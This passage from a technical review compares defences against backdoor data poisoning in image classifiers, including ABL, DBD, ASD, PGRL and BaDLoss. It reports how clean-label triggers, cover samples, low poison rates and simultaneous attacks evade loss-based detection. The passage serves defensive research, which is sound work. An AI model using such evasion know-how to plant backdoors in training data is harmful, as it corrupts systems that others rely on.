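ASD did much worse than chance. It puts half of the data into the suspect pool, so a random split would have caught about 75 of the 150 poisoned images, but ASD caught only 18. The other 132 went into the clean pool with the attacker's labels, which made that pool about 0.5% poisoned, a higher rate than in the original data. The meta-split probably explains this, because one epoch with 150 triggered images may be too short for the copied model to learn the patch.

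The same slowness helps DBD, because a poisoned truck that the model does not yet classify as "bird" keeps a high loss and goes into the suspect pool. DBD put all 150 poisoned images there, along with about 24,400 clean ones. Shen and Sanghavi's trimming rule, which also keeps the samples with the lowest loss, worked at a poison rate of 0.5% for the same reason.

EBD and PGRL both had high detection rates and few false alarms. EBD's result does not generalize far, because the trigger was a small patch, which is easy to damage by altering the picture, and EBD did poorly on triggers that survive such changes. PGRL needs 100 verified images, and its inventors ran the comparison. Confusion training also had only 100 verified images in this comparison, and its false alarms almost disappeared when it had 2,000.

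### ABL at a poison rate of 1%

ABL's inventors had tested a low rate themselves. Li and colleagues poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 and isolated 1%, using a smaller network.

| Attack | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, ABL | Clean accuracy, ABL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.5% | 3.0% | 88.1% |
| Trojan | 97.1% | 3.2% | 87.6% |
| Blend | 99.5% | 8.6% | 84.4% |
| Input-aware | 99.9% | 13.4% | 85.1% |
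| SIG | 62.1% | 0.01% | 88.8% |
| Label-consistent | 54.4% | 0% | 88.5% |

ABL did slightly better here than when 10% of samples were poisoned, where Blend still succeeded 16.2% of the time and the input-aware attack 18.5%. Li and colleagues expected this improvement.

However, the result does not require a good ranking. ABL's unlearning gives the isolated group as much weight as all the other images together. Suppose the poison rate is 1% and only 50 of the 500 isolated images are poisoned. They make up 10% of the group, while the 450 that ABL missed make up 0.9% of the rest. The push to forget the trigger is then 11 times as strong as the push to remember it, the same ratio as at a poison rate of 10% with perfect isolation. A random draw would contain five poisoned images, and the two pushes would cancel out. At a 1% poison rate, ABL therefore has to do much better than chance, but it can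 still work when nine out of ten isolated images are clean.

Li and colleagues do not report the precision of the isolated group at this poisoning rate, and it can't be inferred from clean accuracy. In their experiments, running ABL on completely clean data lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than one percentage point, so even an isolated group full of clean images might not have lowered it noticeably.

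### A benchmark with five poison rates

Wu and colleagues ran 12 attacks against 16 defences at poison rates of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%. They found that the gap in loss ABL relies on is larger when more samples are poisoned. Zhao and Wressnegger subtracted the average loss of poisoned samples from that of clean ones, and also found a smaller difference in the first epochs at lower poison rates.

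With the label-consistent attack on CIFAR-10, all 500 images that ABL isolated were poisoned when the poison rate was 10%, but none were when it was 5%. At the lower rate, ABL therefore unlearned 500 clean images and left the backdoor in place.

A 5% poisoning rate is not low, and ABL handled it when the trigger was a patch and the label was changed. The label-consistent attack is probably different because it poisons only images from the target class. At 10%, every picture labelled "bird" has the trigger. At 5%, half of them are clean, so the model can learn the label from the birds themselves rather than from the trigger.

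The benchmark's results also conflict with those of Li and colleagues, whose version of ABL stopped the label-consistent attack at a rate of 1%. Neither team explains the discrepancy, but the networks differ and the implementation details may too.

With DBD, by contrast, the attack success rate rose with the poison rate in most cases. Wu and colleagues suggest that a filter misses more poisoned samples when there are more to find, which fits DBD's perfect detection at a 0.3% poison rate. A defender therefore has to guess how much of the data is poisoned to choose between ABL and DBD.

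Repairing the model after training is an unreliable fallback. Wu and colleagues tested four methods that fine-tune a finished model on a small set of clean images. As the poison rate grew, attack success after the repair rose and then dropped sharply, so these methods were weakest at intermediate rates. To find out why, the team examined the label-consistent attack. At 5% poison, the backdoored model already classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning images correctly, compared with 92% at 10%. A model that makes almost no mistakes on those images has little to learn from them, so fine-tuning barely changes it.

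### Where the break lies

When the attack adds a patch and changes the label, ABL's ranking seems to stop working once the share of poisoned samples falls to between 1% and 0.3%. Other results suggest the same range. In tests by Gao and colleagues, ASD still worked at 1% but missed most of the poisoned samples at 0.3%. Shen and Sanghavi found that at 0.5%, their model fitted clean samples before poisoned ones.

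This estimate is rough because it combines experiments with different networks, patches and isolation epochs. Results at low poisoning rates may also vary more from run to run. Wu and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which pictures to poison, and the choice clearly affected attack success at 1% but made little difference at 10%.

No single threshold applies to all attacks. In Wu and colleagues' test of the label-consistent attack, the threshold was a poison rate between 5% and 10%. A stronger trigger should lower it, since how fast a model fits poisoned samples depends on the trigger's strength as well as the poison rate.

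The ranking's failure at low poisoning rates also limits what a defender can do at higher rates. When ABL catches 95% of 2,500 poisoned images, 125 remain among 47,500, a rate of 0.26%. A second isolation pass on the remaining data would have to find poison at a rate where the ranking has already failed. HARVEY tries to avoid this by repeatedly retraining on the most suspicious samples to concentrate the poison. But its first split keeps half of the data, so that split can at best double the rate, from 0.3% to 0.6%.

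### Whether such small attacks still work

Li and colleagues' argument about easily learned triggers suggests that attacks with so few poisoned samples would not work. If that were true, failure at low poison rates would matter little.

The argument holds for some attacks. At a poisoning rate of 1%, SIG and the label-consistent attack succeeded only 62% and 54% of the time without any defence. In the comparison at 0.3%, the success rates of the attacks with correct labels and with cover samples fell to 70% and 51%. These attacks are weaker, but a model is still unsafe if they succeed half of the time.

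The patch attack still works when very few images are poisoned. With 150 poisoned images and no defence, it succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 100% at a poison rate of 5%. ABL, PIPD and ASD had stopped finding the patch at the lower rate. Li and colleagues themselves note that the Trojan and input-aware attacks can succeed with 50 or 100 poisoned samples, and at a poison rate of 0.5%, four of their six attacks worked almost every time.

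More recent attacks need even fewer poisoned samples. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate of 95.72% on CIFAR-10 from 20 correctly labelled poisoned images, which make up 0.04% of the training set and 0.4% of the target class. If a defence isolated 1% of the data and ranked every image correctly, 480 of the 500 isolated images would still be clean. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, 520 poisoned images, or 0.4% of the set, gave a success rate above 83%. The paper also tests 7 defences, with 12 more in an appendix, and finds none that consistently removed the backdoor without a substantial loss of accuracy.

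A network trained for 100 epochs processes each of 20 poisoned images 100 times, so it can still learn the trigger long after a defence that inspects the first 10 or 20 epochs has classified the samples.

### A data set with no poison

When no samples are poisoned, how much a defence reduces accuracy depends on what it does with the clean samples it isolates. Zhao and Wressnegger trained models on three clean data sets with six defences and measured their accuracy.

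| Defence | Treatment of suspected samples | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.6% | 98.4% | 62.2% |
| ABL | Unlearns them | 83.4% | 91.8% | 37.5% |
| DBD | Removes their labels | 92.3% | 93.4% | 51.8% |
| VaB | Removes their labels | 94.2% | 92.5% | 58.9% |
| CBD | Trains a second model to differ from the first | 92.9% | 80.5% | 51.0% |
| HARVEY | Discards them | 93.8% | 98.0% | 60.9% |
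| ABCS | Discards them | 94.8% | 98.1% | 61.2% |

Discarding clean samples lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 points, even with ABCS, presumably because the easy images it discards add little. Removing labels did more harm on Tiny ImageNet, where the classes are small and the model's guesses at the missing labels are often wrong. Unlearning lowered accuracy more than the other treatments on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet.

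ABL works almost the same way on a lightly poisoned data set as on a clean one. In the comparison at 0.3% poisoning, only three of the 2,500 images it isolated were poisoned, so the defender risks losing nearly as much accuracy as on a clean data set, and the model probably keeps the backdoor as well.

Checking the labels of the isolated images before unlearning them could prevent some of this damage. When isolation succeeds, nearly all of the images have the same label. This is a strong hint of an attack, although an unusually easy class could produce a similar pattern in clean data. If the labels are mixed, the defender can skip the unlearning and preserve the model's accuracy. But three poisoned images among 2,500 have almost no effect on the mix of labels, so the defender cannot use this check to distinguish a clean data set from one with a working backdoor.

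## Clean-label attacks and correctly labelled trigger samples

A training picture that carries the trigger can have a correct label for two reasons. It may be a poisoned sample from a clean-label attack, such as a bird with the trigger and the label "bird", which is the target label. This sample teaches the model to connect the trigger with "bird". The picture may instead be a cover sample, which belongs to another class, such as a truck with the trigger and the label "truck". Cover samples teach the model to ignore the trigger. They cannot plant a backdoor by themselves, so an attacker uses them alongside poisoned samples with false labels.

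### Which assumption fails

ABL, DBD and ASD each look for a different sign in a sample's loss. The table shows whether that sign still appears.

| Test | Clean-label attack | Changed labels with cover samples |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss early in training marks poison (ABL) | Works if the model learns the trigger early | Fails, because the trigger no longer predicts the label |
| High loss on label-free features marks poison (DBD) | Fails, because the label matches the picture | Works, because the poisoned label is still wrong |
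| A large fall in loss marks poison (ASD) | Weak, because the loss is already low | Fails, because one epoch is too short to fit the poison |

In a clean-label attack, the model can fit a poisoned bird image using either the trigger or the bird itself. Suppose it already recognises birds and gives this image's label a probability of 0.9. The loss is then 0.11 before the model has learned anything about the trigger. DBD puts the image in the clean pool because it fits its label. ASD measures how far the loss falls, and this loss can hardly fall any further. Only ABL's test can still work, because a model that also learns the trigger might raise the probability to 0.999, which would rank the image's loss below those of ordinary birds.

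The real bird also makes the model learn the trigger more slowly. A patched truck labelled "bird" keeps pushing up the "bird" score with a strength (1 − p) of about 0.99 until the model learns the patch. The patched bird pushes with a strength of only 0.1 once the model recognises birds. A model can learn a rare trigger from false labels because of this late push, which is much weaker when the labels are correct.

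Cover samples contain the trigger but keep their correct labels, so the trigger no longer reliably predicts the false label on the poisoned samples. Suppose 1,000 training pictures have the trigger. Half are poisoned samples labelled "bird", and the other half are cover samples from other classes. A model that uses only the trigger does best by giving "bird" a probability of 0.5. Its loss on the poisoned samples is then 0.69, whereas it would be close to zero without the cover samples. That is above ABL's threshold of 0.5, and many easy clean pictures will have a lower loss.

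To do better, the model has to work out which triggered pictures are labelled as birds. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, point out that these pictures are chosen at random, so the model needs the content of each picture as well as the trigger. They introduced the Adaptive Blend attack to defeat a different kind of defence, which looks for a separate cluster of poisoned samples in the network's internal features. Other researchers later noticed that, as a side effect, the model also fits the poisoned samples more slowly.

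### Early successes against clean-label attacks

The original papers gave little reason to think that correct labels would defeat the method. ABL cut the success rates of SIG and the label-consistent attack to below 0.1% on CIFAR-10. On traffic signs, Li and colleagues found that SIG's success rate fell from 97.1% to 5.1%.

Huang and colleagues tested DBD on two versions of the label-consistent attack, one distorting the images more strongly than the other. Poisoned samples made up 2.5% of the training set, or a quarter of the target class. DBD cut the attack success rate from over 99% to 0.01% for the weaker distortion and 0.34% for the stronger one. Clean accuracy fell by 5.2 and 3.4 points respectively, more than in their tests with changed labels. ASD reduced the same attack's success rate to 0.9%, and Gao and colleagues measured 0.1% for DBD and 1.3% for ABL.

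For DBD and ASD, all of this evidence comes from one unusual clean-label attack. The attack distorts images so that their real content is hard to recognise, so some of the poisoned bird images may look mislabelled even though their labels are correct. Its trigger is also a small patch, which random crops often damage during DBD's label-free training.

Huang and colleagues gave a reason to expect DBD to work here. In their maps of the label-free features, the poisoned samples lay close to other pictures of their true class. For a truck labelled "bird", this means that the features ignore the patch. It is much weaker evidence when the poisoned sample is a bird labelled "bird", because that sample would lie near other birds whether or not the network had learned the trigger. The attack's success depends on where a truck with the trigger lies when somebody uses the finished model, and the maps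 show only training samples.

Later tests used more varied attacks. Xu, Yang and colleagues poisoned half of the target class on CIFAR-10 and measured these attack success rates.

| Attack | No defence | ABL | DBD | ASD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-consistent | 98.4% | 5.2% | 98.3% | 9.8% |
| SIG | 93.9% | 0.4% | 97.5% | 99.5% |
| CTRL | 95.9% | 2.4% | 57.8% | 89.3% |

ABL stopped all three attacks, though its clean accuracy was 5 to 11 points lower than that of the undefended models. DBD stopped none, not even the label-consistent attack, which it had stopped in its own paper. The larger share of poison may explain part of this. Two teams found attack success rates below 1% with a quarter of the class poisoned. With half of it poisoned, Zhao and Wressnegger found a rate of 100% in one paper and 3.9% in another, so the amount of poison can't be the whole explanation.

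### How label-free training learns a trigger

DBD assumes that a network trained without labels cannot link the trigger to the target class. Li, Pang and colleagues (2022) showed in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* that the network can learn this link from the pictures alone. Their attack, CTRL, adds a faint pattern only to pictures of the target class.

Li, Pang and colleagues use a simplified model to analyse what happens when SimCLR, DBD's usual method for learning features, matches two altered copies of a triggered bird. They assume that the features of the triggered picture are a mixture,

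features = (1 − α) × bird + α × trigger,

where α is the share that comes from the trigger. The similarity between two copies of the picture then splits into parts with these weights:

- (1 − α)² for the similarity of bird to bird
- α² for the similarity of trigger to trigger
- α(1 − α), counted twice, for the similarity of bird to trigger

If α is 0.3, the weights are 0.49, 0.09 and 0.42. Training raises the total, so it also pulls the trigger's features towards those of birds. The calculation uses no labels. A classifier later trained on these features will tend to classify a truck with the trigger as a bird, even if the training set contained no trucks with the trigger.

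This simple model of how features mix is only approximate, but it explains why the attacker's choice of pictures matters so much. In a dirty-label attack, the trigger appears on trucks, horses and ships, so the same process pulls the trigger's features towards several classes. In a clean-label attack, the trigger appears only on birds, even when the labels are removed.

The trigger also has to survive the alterations. With SimCLR on CIFAR-10 and a poison rate of 1%, or a tenth of the target class, CTRL, whose pattern covers the whole picture, succeeded 85.3% of the time. A patch succeeded 33.2% of the time when placed at random and 10.5% when fixed in one corner, which is about chance for ten classes. Huang and colleagues were therefore right that strong alterations can keep a network from learning a corner patch like the one in the label-consistent attack, but their argument does not extend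 to patterns that cover the whole picture.

Switching to a different label-free method does not solve the problem. CTRL succeeded 61.9% of the time with BYOL, which Huang and colleagues had offered as an alternative to SimCLR, and 74.9% with a related method called SimSiam. It was weaker on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, succeeding between 20% and 39% of the time. That is a poor result for the attacker, because a 1% poison rate on that dataset is about as many images as a whole class.

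Huang and colleagues cited earlier attacks on label-free training but considered them out of scope because they believed these attacks required control over more than the data. They were wrong about at least one of the cited papers. The attacker in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* only adds a trigger to some of the unlabelled pictures, which is well within DBD's threat model.

### The frequency trigger at two poison rates

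In *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Guo, Pintor and colleagues compare eight defences at poison rates of 5% and 0.3%. The attacks they test include CTRL, which they call Freq. On CIFAR-10, 5% is 2,500 images, or half of the target class, and 0.3% is 150 images, or 3% of the class. The table gives detection and false alarm rates.

| Defence | Detection, 5% poison | False alarms, 5% poison | Detection, 0.3% poison | False alarms, 0.3% poison |
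|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | 93% | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| PIPD | 91% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| ASD | 91% | 49% | 62% | 49% |
| VaB | 100% | 41% | 100% | 48% |
| DBD | 30% | 51% | 64% | 49% |
| Confusion training | 100% | 56% | 73% | 67% |
| EBD | 30% | 18% | 91% | 80% |

Correct labels alone did not defeat ABL, which found about 2,325 of the 2,500 poisoned images at the higher rate but only one or two of the 150 at the lower rate. When half of the pictures labelled "bird" share a pattern, the pattern is a very useful clue and the model picks it up early, but when only 3% share it, the model learns to recognise birds instead.

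At 5% poison, DBD did worse than a random split. It put about 750 of the poisoned images in the suspect pool and left 1,750 in the clean pool, where they made up 7% of the images. One would expect this if the label-free features of the poisoned bird images are unusually typical of birds.

Guo and colleagues report that the attack success rate after DBD was above 89% at both 5% and 0.3% poison. Without any defence, the attack succeeded 99% of the time at 5% poison but only 70% of the time at 0.3%, so DBD apparently made the weaker attack more successful. A possible reason is that ordinary training uses labels that reward the network for recognising birds, which it can easily do while ignoring a rare trigger, whereas SimCLR rewards it for using anything that helps to match two copies of the same picture. They also ran the label-free stage for 1,000 epochs, which leaves plenty of time to learn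 a faint pattern.

ASD's 91% detection rate is surprising, because the loss on a triggered bird can't fall much. Possibly, the loss on most clean samples hardly falls at all, so even a small fall can be enough for the meta-split to flag a picture. If the copied model learns the trigger, the probability it assigns to a triggered bird's label might rise from 0.95 to 0.999, which would lower the symmetric cross-entropy by roughly 0.5.

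Guo and colleagues' result still conflicts with that of Xu, Yang and colleagues. Both teams poisoned half of the target class with the same attack, but after ASD it succeeded less than 10% of the time in Guo and colleagues' comparison and 89.3% of the time in the other. Guo and colleagues enlarged the clean pool by five images every ten epochs, more slowly than Gao and colleagues, who introduced ASD and added ten images per class every five epochs. Gao and colleagues had found that adding images too quickly lets the label-consistent attack through, so the slower schedule may have helped. The two comparisons also used different networks.

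### Finding the poison is not always enough

VaB found all of the poisoned images at both rates but still failed to stop the attack, because it trains on suspicious samples using the model's own guesses in place of the original labels. DBD and ASD do the same.

Removing the label works for a patched truck labelled "bird", because the model guesses "truck". But for a correctly labelled bird with the same patch, the model guesses "bird", which restores the label the defence removed. The model therefore still learns from the picture to associate the trigger with birds.

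Studies of semi-supervised learning, which trains on labelled and unlabelled data together, had already found this weakness. In *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data* (2022), an attacker who knew neither the data nor the network planted a strong backdoor by poisoning 0.2% of the training data. *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022) reached a similar conclusion for an attacker with no control over labels. The success of that attack depended on which labels the model predicted for the poisoned samples, and the trigger had to survive the random alterations used in training.

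Both results concern unlabelled data in general, not a defence's suspect pool, but they should also apply to DBD, ASD and VaB, whose last stage is ordinary semi-supervised learning. A defence that finds clean-label poison should therefore discard it or unlearn it. ABL unlearns it, which helps explain why it did so much better than DBD on the three clean-label attacks.

### Cover samples delay the fitting of poison

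Guo and colleagues tested cover samples with Adaptive Blend. They trained a network for ten epochs and ranked the training set by loss. With Adaptive Blend, a randomly chosen poisoned sample was more likely than not to have a higher loss than a randomly chosen clean one, at both poison rates. With the patch attack and the frequency trigger, the poisoned sample was more likely to have the lower loss at both rates.

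| Defence | Detection, 5% poison | False alarms, 5% poison | Detection, 0.3% poison | False alarms, 0.3% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | 0% | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| PIPD | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ASD | 39% | 51% | 33% | 50% |
| VaB | 5% | 25% | 8% | 45% |
| DBD | 97% | 47% | 100% | 50% |
| Confusion training | 91% | 62% | 64% | 69% |
| EBD | 29% | 27% | 21% | 19% |

ABL found 95% of the patch attack's samples at a poison rate of 5%, but it found none of these. The 2,500 images it isolated were all, or nearly all, clean. Raising the poison rate helped ABL with the frequency trigger, but it does not help here, because the cover samples contradict the trigger rule at any poison rate.

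PIPD starts from the group of samples that ABL isolates, and it failed along with ABL. The PIPD paper had reported that the method stops Adaptive Blend, but Guo and colleagues could reproduce this only when they left the cover samples out of the training set. The earlier result is therefore weak evidence that PIPD stops the full attack.

ASD's model should give the poisoned samples a high loss, because their labels are wrong. If the loss stays high after the copied model trains on them for one epoch, the meta-split wrongly classifies them as clean hard samples and moves them into the clean pool with their false labels. This account fits both ASD's worse performance than a random split at both rates and the 34.8% success rate that Zhao and Wressnegger measured for Adaptive Blend after ASD.

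DBD detected 97% and 100% of the poison. It checks only whether a label matches its image, and cover samples don't change the mismatch between a picture of a truck and the label "bird". They may even help DBD, because a triggered truck labelled "truck" has a low loss and goes into the clean pool, where it trains the model to ignore the trigger.

Cover samples make the attack less likely to succeed. Without a defence, Adaptive Blend succeeded 82% of the time at a poison rate of 5% and 51% at 0.3%, while the patch attack succeeded at least 99% of the time at both rates.

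### Opposite failures

The failures of ABL and DBD are close to mirror images.

| Attack | ABL | DBD |
|---|---|---|
| Patch with changed labels, 5% poison | Finds it | Finds it |
| Patch with changed labels, 0.3% poison | Misses it | Finds it |
| Changed labels with cover samples, either rate | Misses it | Finds it |
| Correct labels, 5% poison | Finds it | Misses most of it |
| Correct labels, 0.3% poison | Misses it | Misses a third of it |

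ABL relies on the model learning the trigger quickly, and DBD relies on poisoned samples having wrong labels. An attack that removes one of these signs usually leaves the other, so a defence that checks for both should cover most cases. Neither ABL nor DBD handles a small number of correctly labelled trigger samples, however.

The CLIP-guided defence of Xu, Yang and colleagues combines two such checks. It flags a picture if CLIP, the outside model, rates its label among the 10% least plausible in the data set, or if its loss is among the lowest 10% after a model has trained on the suspect data for five epochs. In their comparison on CIFAR-10, all three clean-label attacks succeeded at most 0.1% of the time against this defence. Each check flagged 5,000 images, twice the number of poisoned ones, so its ranking did not have to be perfect. The comparison does not include Adaptive Blend. CLIP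 should recognise that attack's false labels, but the defence still depends on fast fitting to catch its few correctly labelled samples.

### Prototype-guided robust learning

Guo and colleagues propose prototype-guided robust learning (PGRL), a defence that also combines two checks. It needs ten verified clean images per class, or 100 in total for CIFAR-10. The network first trains on these images alone for five epochs.

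One check, label consistency verification, tests whether an image resembles the class it is labelled as. PGRL averages the features of the ten verified images in each class to get a prototype for that class. It then compares every training image with all the prototypes and trains only on images whose nearest prototype matches their label.

An undertrained network may place nearly every picture near the same prototype. PGRL therefore adjusts the matching so that each class receives roughly its share of the pictures. Without this adjustment, clean accuracy fell from 92% to 16% and the patch attack succeeded 99% of the time.

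The other check, weighted cross-entropy, asks whether a picture looks unusual among pictures with the same label. PGRL computes a score q that is high when the picture's features are close to those of a verified image with that label. It turns the score into a weight,

w = 1 if q is above a threshold τ, and otherwise w = 2 × (q − q_min) / (τ − q_min) − 1,

where q_min is the lowest score in the data set. A picture at the threshold gets a weight of 1, one halfway down gets 0, and the most unusual one gets −1. PGRL multiplies each picture's loss by its weight, so a negative weight makes the model unlearn the picture. As in PIPD, the unlearning stops once the model no longer gives the picture its label. Guo and colleagues set τ so that 90% of the pictures keep their full weight.

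The two checks fail on different attacks. The table gives detection rates, with the figure for 5% poison before the one for 0.3%.

| Version | Patch, changed labels | Adaptive Blend | Frequency trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label consistency only | 1%, 5% | 98%, 95% | 0%, 0% |
| Weighted cross-entropy only | 98%, 99% | 99%, 7% | 91%, 97% |
| PGRL | 99%, 100% | 96%, 86% | 93%, 93% |

Label consistency misses the frequency trigger because those labels are correct. Its failure on the patch attack is harder to explain, because a truck labelled "bird" is just what it should catch. Unlike in DBD, the features keep changing while the network trains with labels. If label consistency misses a few patched trucks at the start, the network quickly learns the patch and moves all the other patched trucks close to the "bird" prototype. Cover samples prevent this by slowing the learning of the trigger. The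 loss curves support this explanation. Training with label consistency alone produced a backdoored model on the patch attack, but a clean one when Guo and colleagues added cover samples.

Weighted cross-entropy, by contrast, works only when the network has learned the trigger well enough to separate the poisoned pictures from the others. With a few poisoned samples and cover samples, the network did not learn it that well, and the attack succeeded more than 82% of the time. The other check works when the network learns the trigger this slowly, so the two checks complement each other.

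Guo and colleagues report that, with both checks, clean accuracy was above 91% and attack success below 2% for all three attacks at both rates. PGRL's precision is much lower when poison is rare. For the frequency trigger at 0.3%, it flagged about 140 poisoned images and roughly 1,500 clean ones. Clean accuracy stayed high, probably because many clean images have weights only slightly below zero and the unlearning has a stopping point.

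PGRL took 4.4 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.8 for ordinary training and 9.2 for DBD. On a set of 540,000 ImageNet pictures, it reduced the patch attack's success from 97% to 1% and clean accuracy from 67% to 66%. It also reduced the success of Combat, another clean-label attack, from 92% to 0%. With only one verified image per class, the patch attack still succeeded just 1% of the time, but clean accuracy dropped to 87%.

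The researchers who developed PGRL produced these results and chose the settings for the competing defences. PGRL also relies more on verified images than ASD does, because it uses them throughout training. Some of its lead over ABL and DBD, which use no verified images, must come from this extra information. Such images can help a lot, since confusion training found almost all the poisoned samples in all three attacks once it had 2,000 of them.

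An attacker could combine correct labels with cover samples to try to defeat both checks, but when Guo and colleagues tested this with the frequency trigger, the attack failed even without a defence. Its success rate fell from 99% to 2% at a poison rate of 5%. The trigger adds little for a model that can already recognise the bird, and the cover samples remove even that small benefit.

An attacker who knew the defence, the training data and the network had more success with a trigger optimised against PGRL. The trigger succeeded 66% of the time at a poison rate of 5%, but it also fooled the model 64% of the time when PGRL trained on unpoisoned data. The attack mostly exploits a weakness the model has even without poisoning, so removing poisoned samples would not stop it.

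## Poison that is learned slowly and attackers who know the test

Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) looks for samples that a model fits unusually fast. But a model can also fit poisoned samples unusually slowly, or their loss can start high and then drop below that of clean samples. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* tracked the average loss for seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and found that all seven differed from clean data, but not all in the same direction.

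### Faster, slower and both

The table shows the loss on poisoned samples for five of the attacks. The patch, single-pixel and frequency results come from a run with all seven attacks in the data at once.

| Attack | Trigger | Loss compared with clean samples |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | A checkerboard of four pixels in the corner | Close to it |
| Single-pixel | One changed pixel in the corner | Higher throughout |
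| Random blend | Faint random noise over the picture | Falls more slowly at low poison rates, faster at high ones |
| Frequency | Extra peaks among the picture's spatial frequencies | Higher at first, lower later |
| Narcissus | An optimised pattern, on correctly labelled pictures | Higher until epoch 10, lower afterwards |

The other two attacks were SIG, with its faint stripes, and a blended dimple pattern. The frequency attack changes labels, unlike CTRL's frequency trigger.

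The team recorded its defence's losses on CIFAR-10 without augmentation. Random cropping, which Wu and colleagues suspected of slowing the learning of some BadNets samples in their benchmark, therefore can't explain why the model learned the single-pixel attack slowly. The weak trigger and the low poison rate are more likely reasons. Most of the attacks poisoned about 1% of the training set, and Narcissus poisoned only 25 images.

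The choice of epoch also matters when a defence compares losses to detect Narcissus. The poisoned samples have unusually high loss in epoch 5, about the same average loss as clean samples around epoch 10, and unusually low loss by epoch 20.

### Measuring the distance from clean trajectories

The team's defence, BaDLoss, compares each sample's whole loss trajectory with the trajectories of samples known to be clean.

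1. The defender verifies 250 clean samples and leaves them in the training set.
2. A model trains on all the data for 30% of the usual number of epochs, which is 30 epochs on CIFAR-10. The training program records every sample's loss after each epoch.
3. For each sample, the program finds the 50 verified samples with the most similar trajectories and averages the distances to them.
4. It discards the 40% of samples with the largest average distance.
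5. A new model trains from scratch on the rest.

The distance between two trajectories is

distance = √[(difference in epoch 1)² + (difference in epoch 2)² + … + (difference in epoch T)²].

BaDLoss takes the logarithm of the average distance, which does not change the ranking. It also ignores epochs when the average loss over the whole data set suddenly jumps, because training on several attacks at once can be unstable.

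In this invented example, training lasts three epochs and there are only two verified samples. Sample A has losses of 1.8, 1.2 and 0.8, and sample B has losses of 1.6, 1.0 and 0.6. The fast poisoned sample's losses differ from A's by 1.0, 1.0 and 0.8, so its distance from A is √(1.00 + 1.00 + 0.64) = 1.62.

| Sample | Losses in epochs 1, 2 and 3 | Distance to A | Distance to B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
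| Ordinary clean | 1.7, 1.0, 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Poisoned, too fast | 0.8, 0.2, 0.0 | 1.62 | 1.28 | 1.45 |
| Poisoned, too slow | 2.6, 2.2, 1.6 | 1.51 | 1.85 | 1.68 |
| Poisoned, slow and then fast | 2.4, 1.1, 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Clean but hard | 2.2, 2.0, 1.7 | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.44 |

Squaring removes the sign of each difference, so a loss that is too high counts as much as one that is too low. ABL's rule would flag the fast sample but treat the slow one as clean. The fourth sample has an ordinary loss in epoch 2 and stands out only in the epochs on either side.

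The hard clean sample is about as far from A and B as the fast poisoned one. Using the nearest verified samples should help, because a hard picture can then match other hard pictures. But the average covers 50 of the 250 verified samples, so if fewer than 50 resemble a particular clean picture, the average includes samples of other kinds and the picture's score rises.

BaDLoss needs little extra computation. On CIFAR-10, it trains for 30 epochs on all the data and 100 epochs on 60% of it, which is about as much work as 90 epochs on the full dataset. The recorded losses for the 1.2 million images in the full ImageNet set take up 72 megabytes.

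### Several attacks at once

Most experiments on these defences use one attack at a time. A data set collected from the internet could contain poison from several attackers, or from one attacker trying several methods. The team therefore combined all seven attacks on CIFAR-10, poisoning about 8% of the training set in total, with at most one trigger per picture. The undefended model learned every attack to some degree, and its clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

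An attack can also work better when the data contains other attacks. On traffic signs, the single-pixel attack succeeded 1% of the time alone and 93% of the time alongside others.

The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with all seven attacks present.

| Attack | No defence | ABL, modified | BaDLoss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 91.6% | 94.0% | 1.7% |
| Single-pixel | 35.0% | 71.3% | 0.9% |
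| Random blend | 99.3% | 99.1% | 6.2% |
| Pattern blend | 96.7% | 99.9% | 4.3% |
| SIG | 45.4% | 62.9% | 33.5% |
| Narcissus | 99.9% | 5.0% | 7.8% |
| Frequency | 100% | 14.9% | 1.4% |
| Average clean accuracy | 91.8% | 90.7% | 88.4% |

BaDLoss left an average attack success rate of 7.98% on CIFAR-10 and 10.29% on traffic signs. The eight other defences averaged 63.44% and 74.83%. (The 2024 preprint of *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* gave averages of 64.48% and 84.28% for only six other defences.) On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with about 9,500 training pictures, BaDLoss averaged 19.17% and the others 41.74%.

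These averages don't show that one defence, CBD, had a slightly lower attack success rate than BaDLoss on traffic signs, averaging 9.66%. CBD trains a second model to differ from a briefly trained first one. However, its clean accuracy was only 72%, compared with 95% for BaDLoss.

A defence that works against single attacks can fail when several are used at once. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a possible trigger for each class and looks for a class whose trigger is unusually small. On traffic signs, it left an average attack success rate of 9.7% against single attacks, but 89.2% when all the attacks were present, the same as without a defence. If many classes have a small trigger, none stands out. ABL has a similar problem, because samples from the attack that the model fits fastest can fill the isolated group.

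The comparison is less informative about ABL itself because the team tested a modified version. They found ABL's unlearning unstable, so they removed the 15% of samples with the lowest loss and trained a new model on the rest. Unlike unlearning, removal works only if it catches nearly all the poison. With the modified version, the average success rate of single attacks was still 81.3%. Most of these attacks used a poison rate of about 1%, at which ABL had worked well in its inventors' own tests.

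The published result for random blend is also uncertain. The team reported a success rate of 6.2% when BaDLoss discards the standard 40% of the data, but 29.7% at the same setting in the experiment that varied the discarded share. Using the higher figure raises the average over the seven attacks from 7.98% to 11.35%. With a 34-layer network, random blend succeeded 77.5% of the time. A possible reason is that a model fits random blend samples more slowly than clean data at low poison rates and faster at high ones, so at some rate in between they may look almost normal.

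### Single attacks

BaDLoss also worked well against single attacks on CIFAR-10, but less well on traffic signs.

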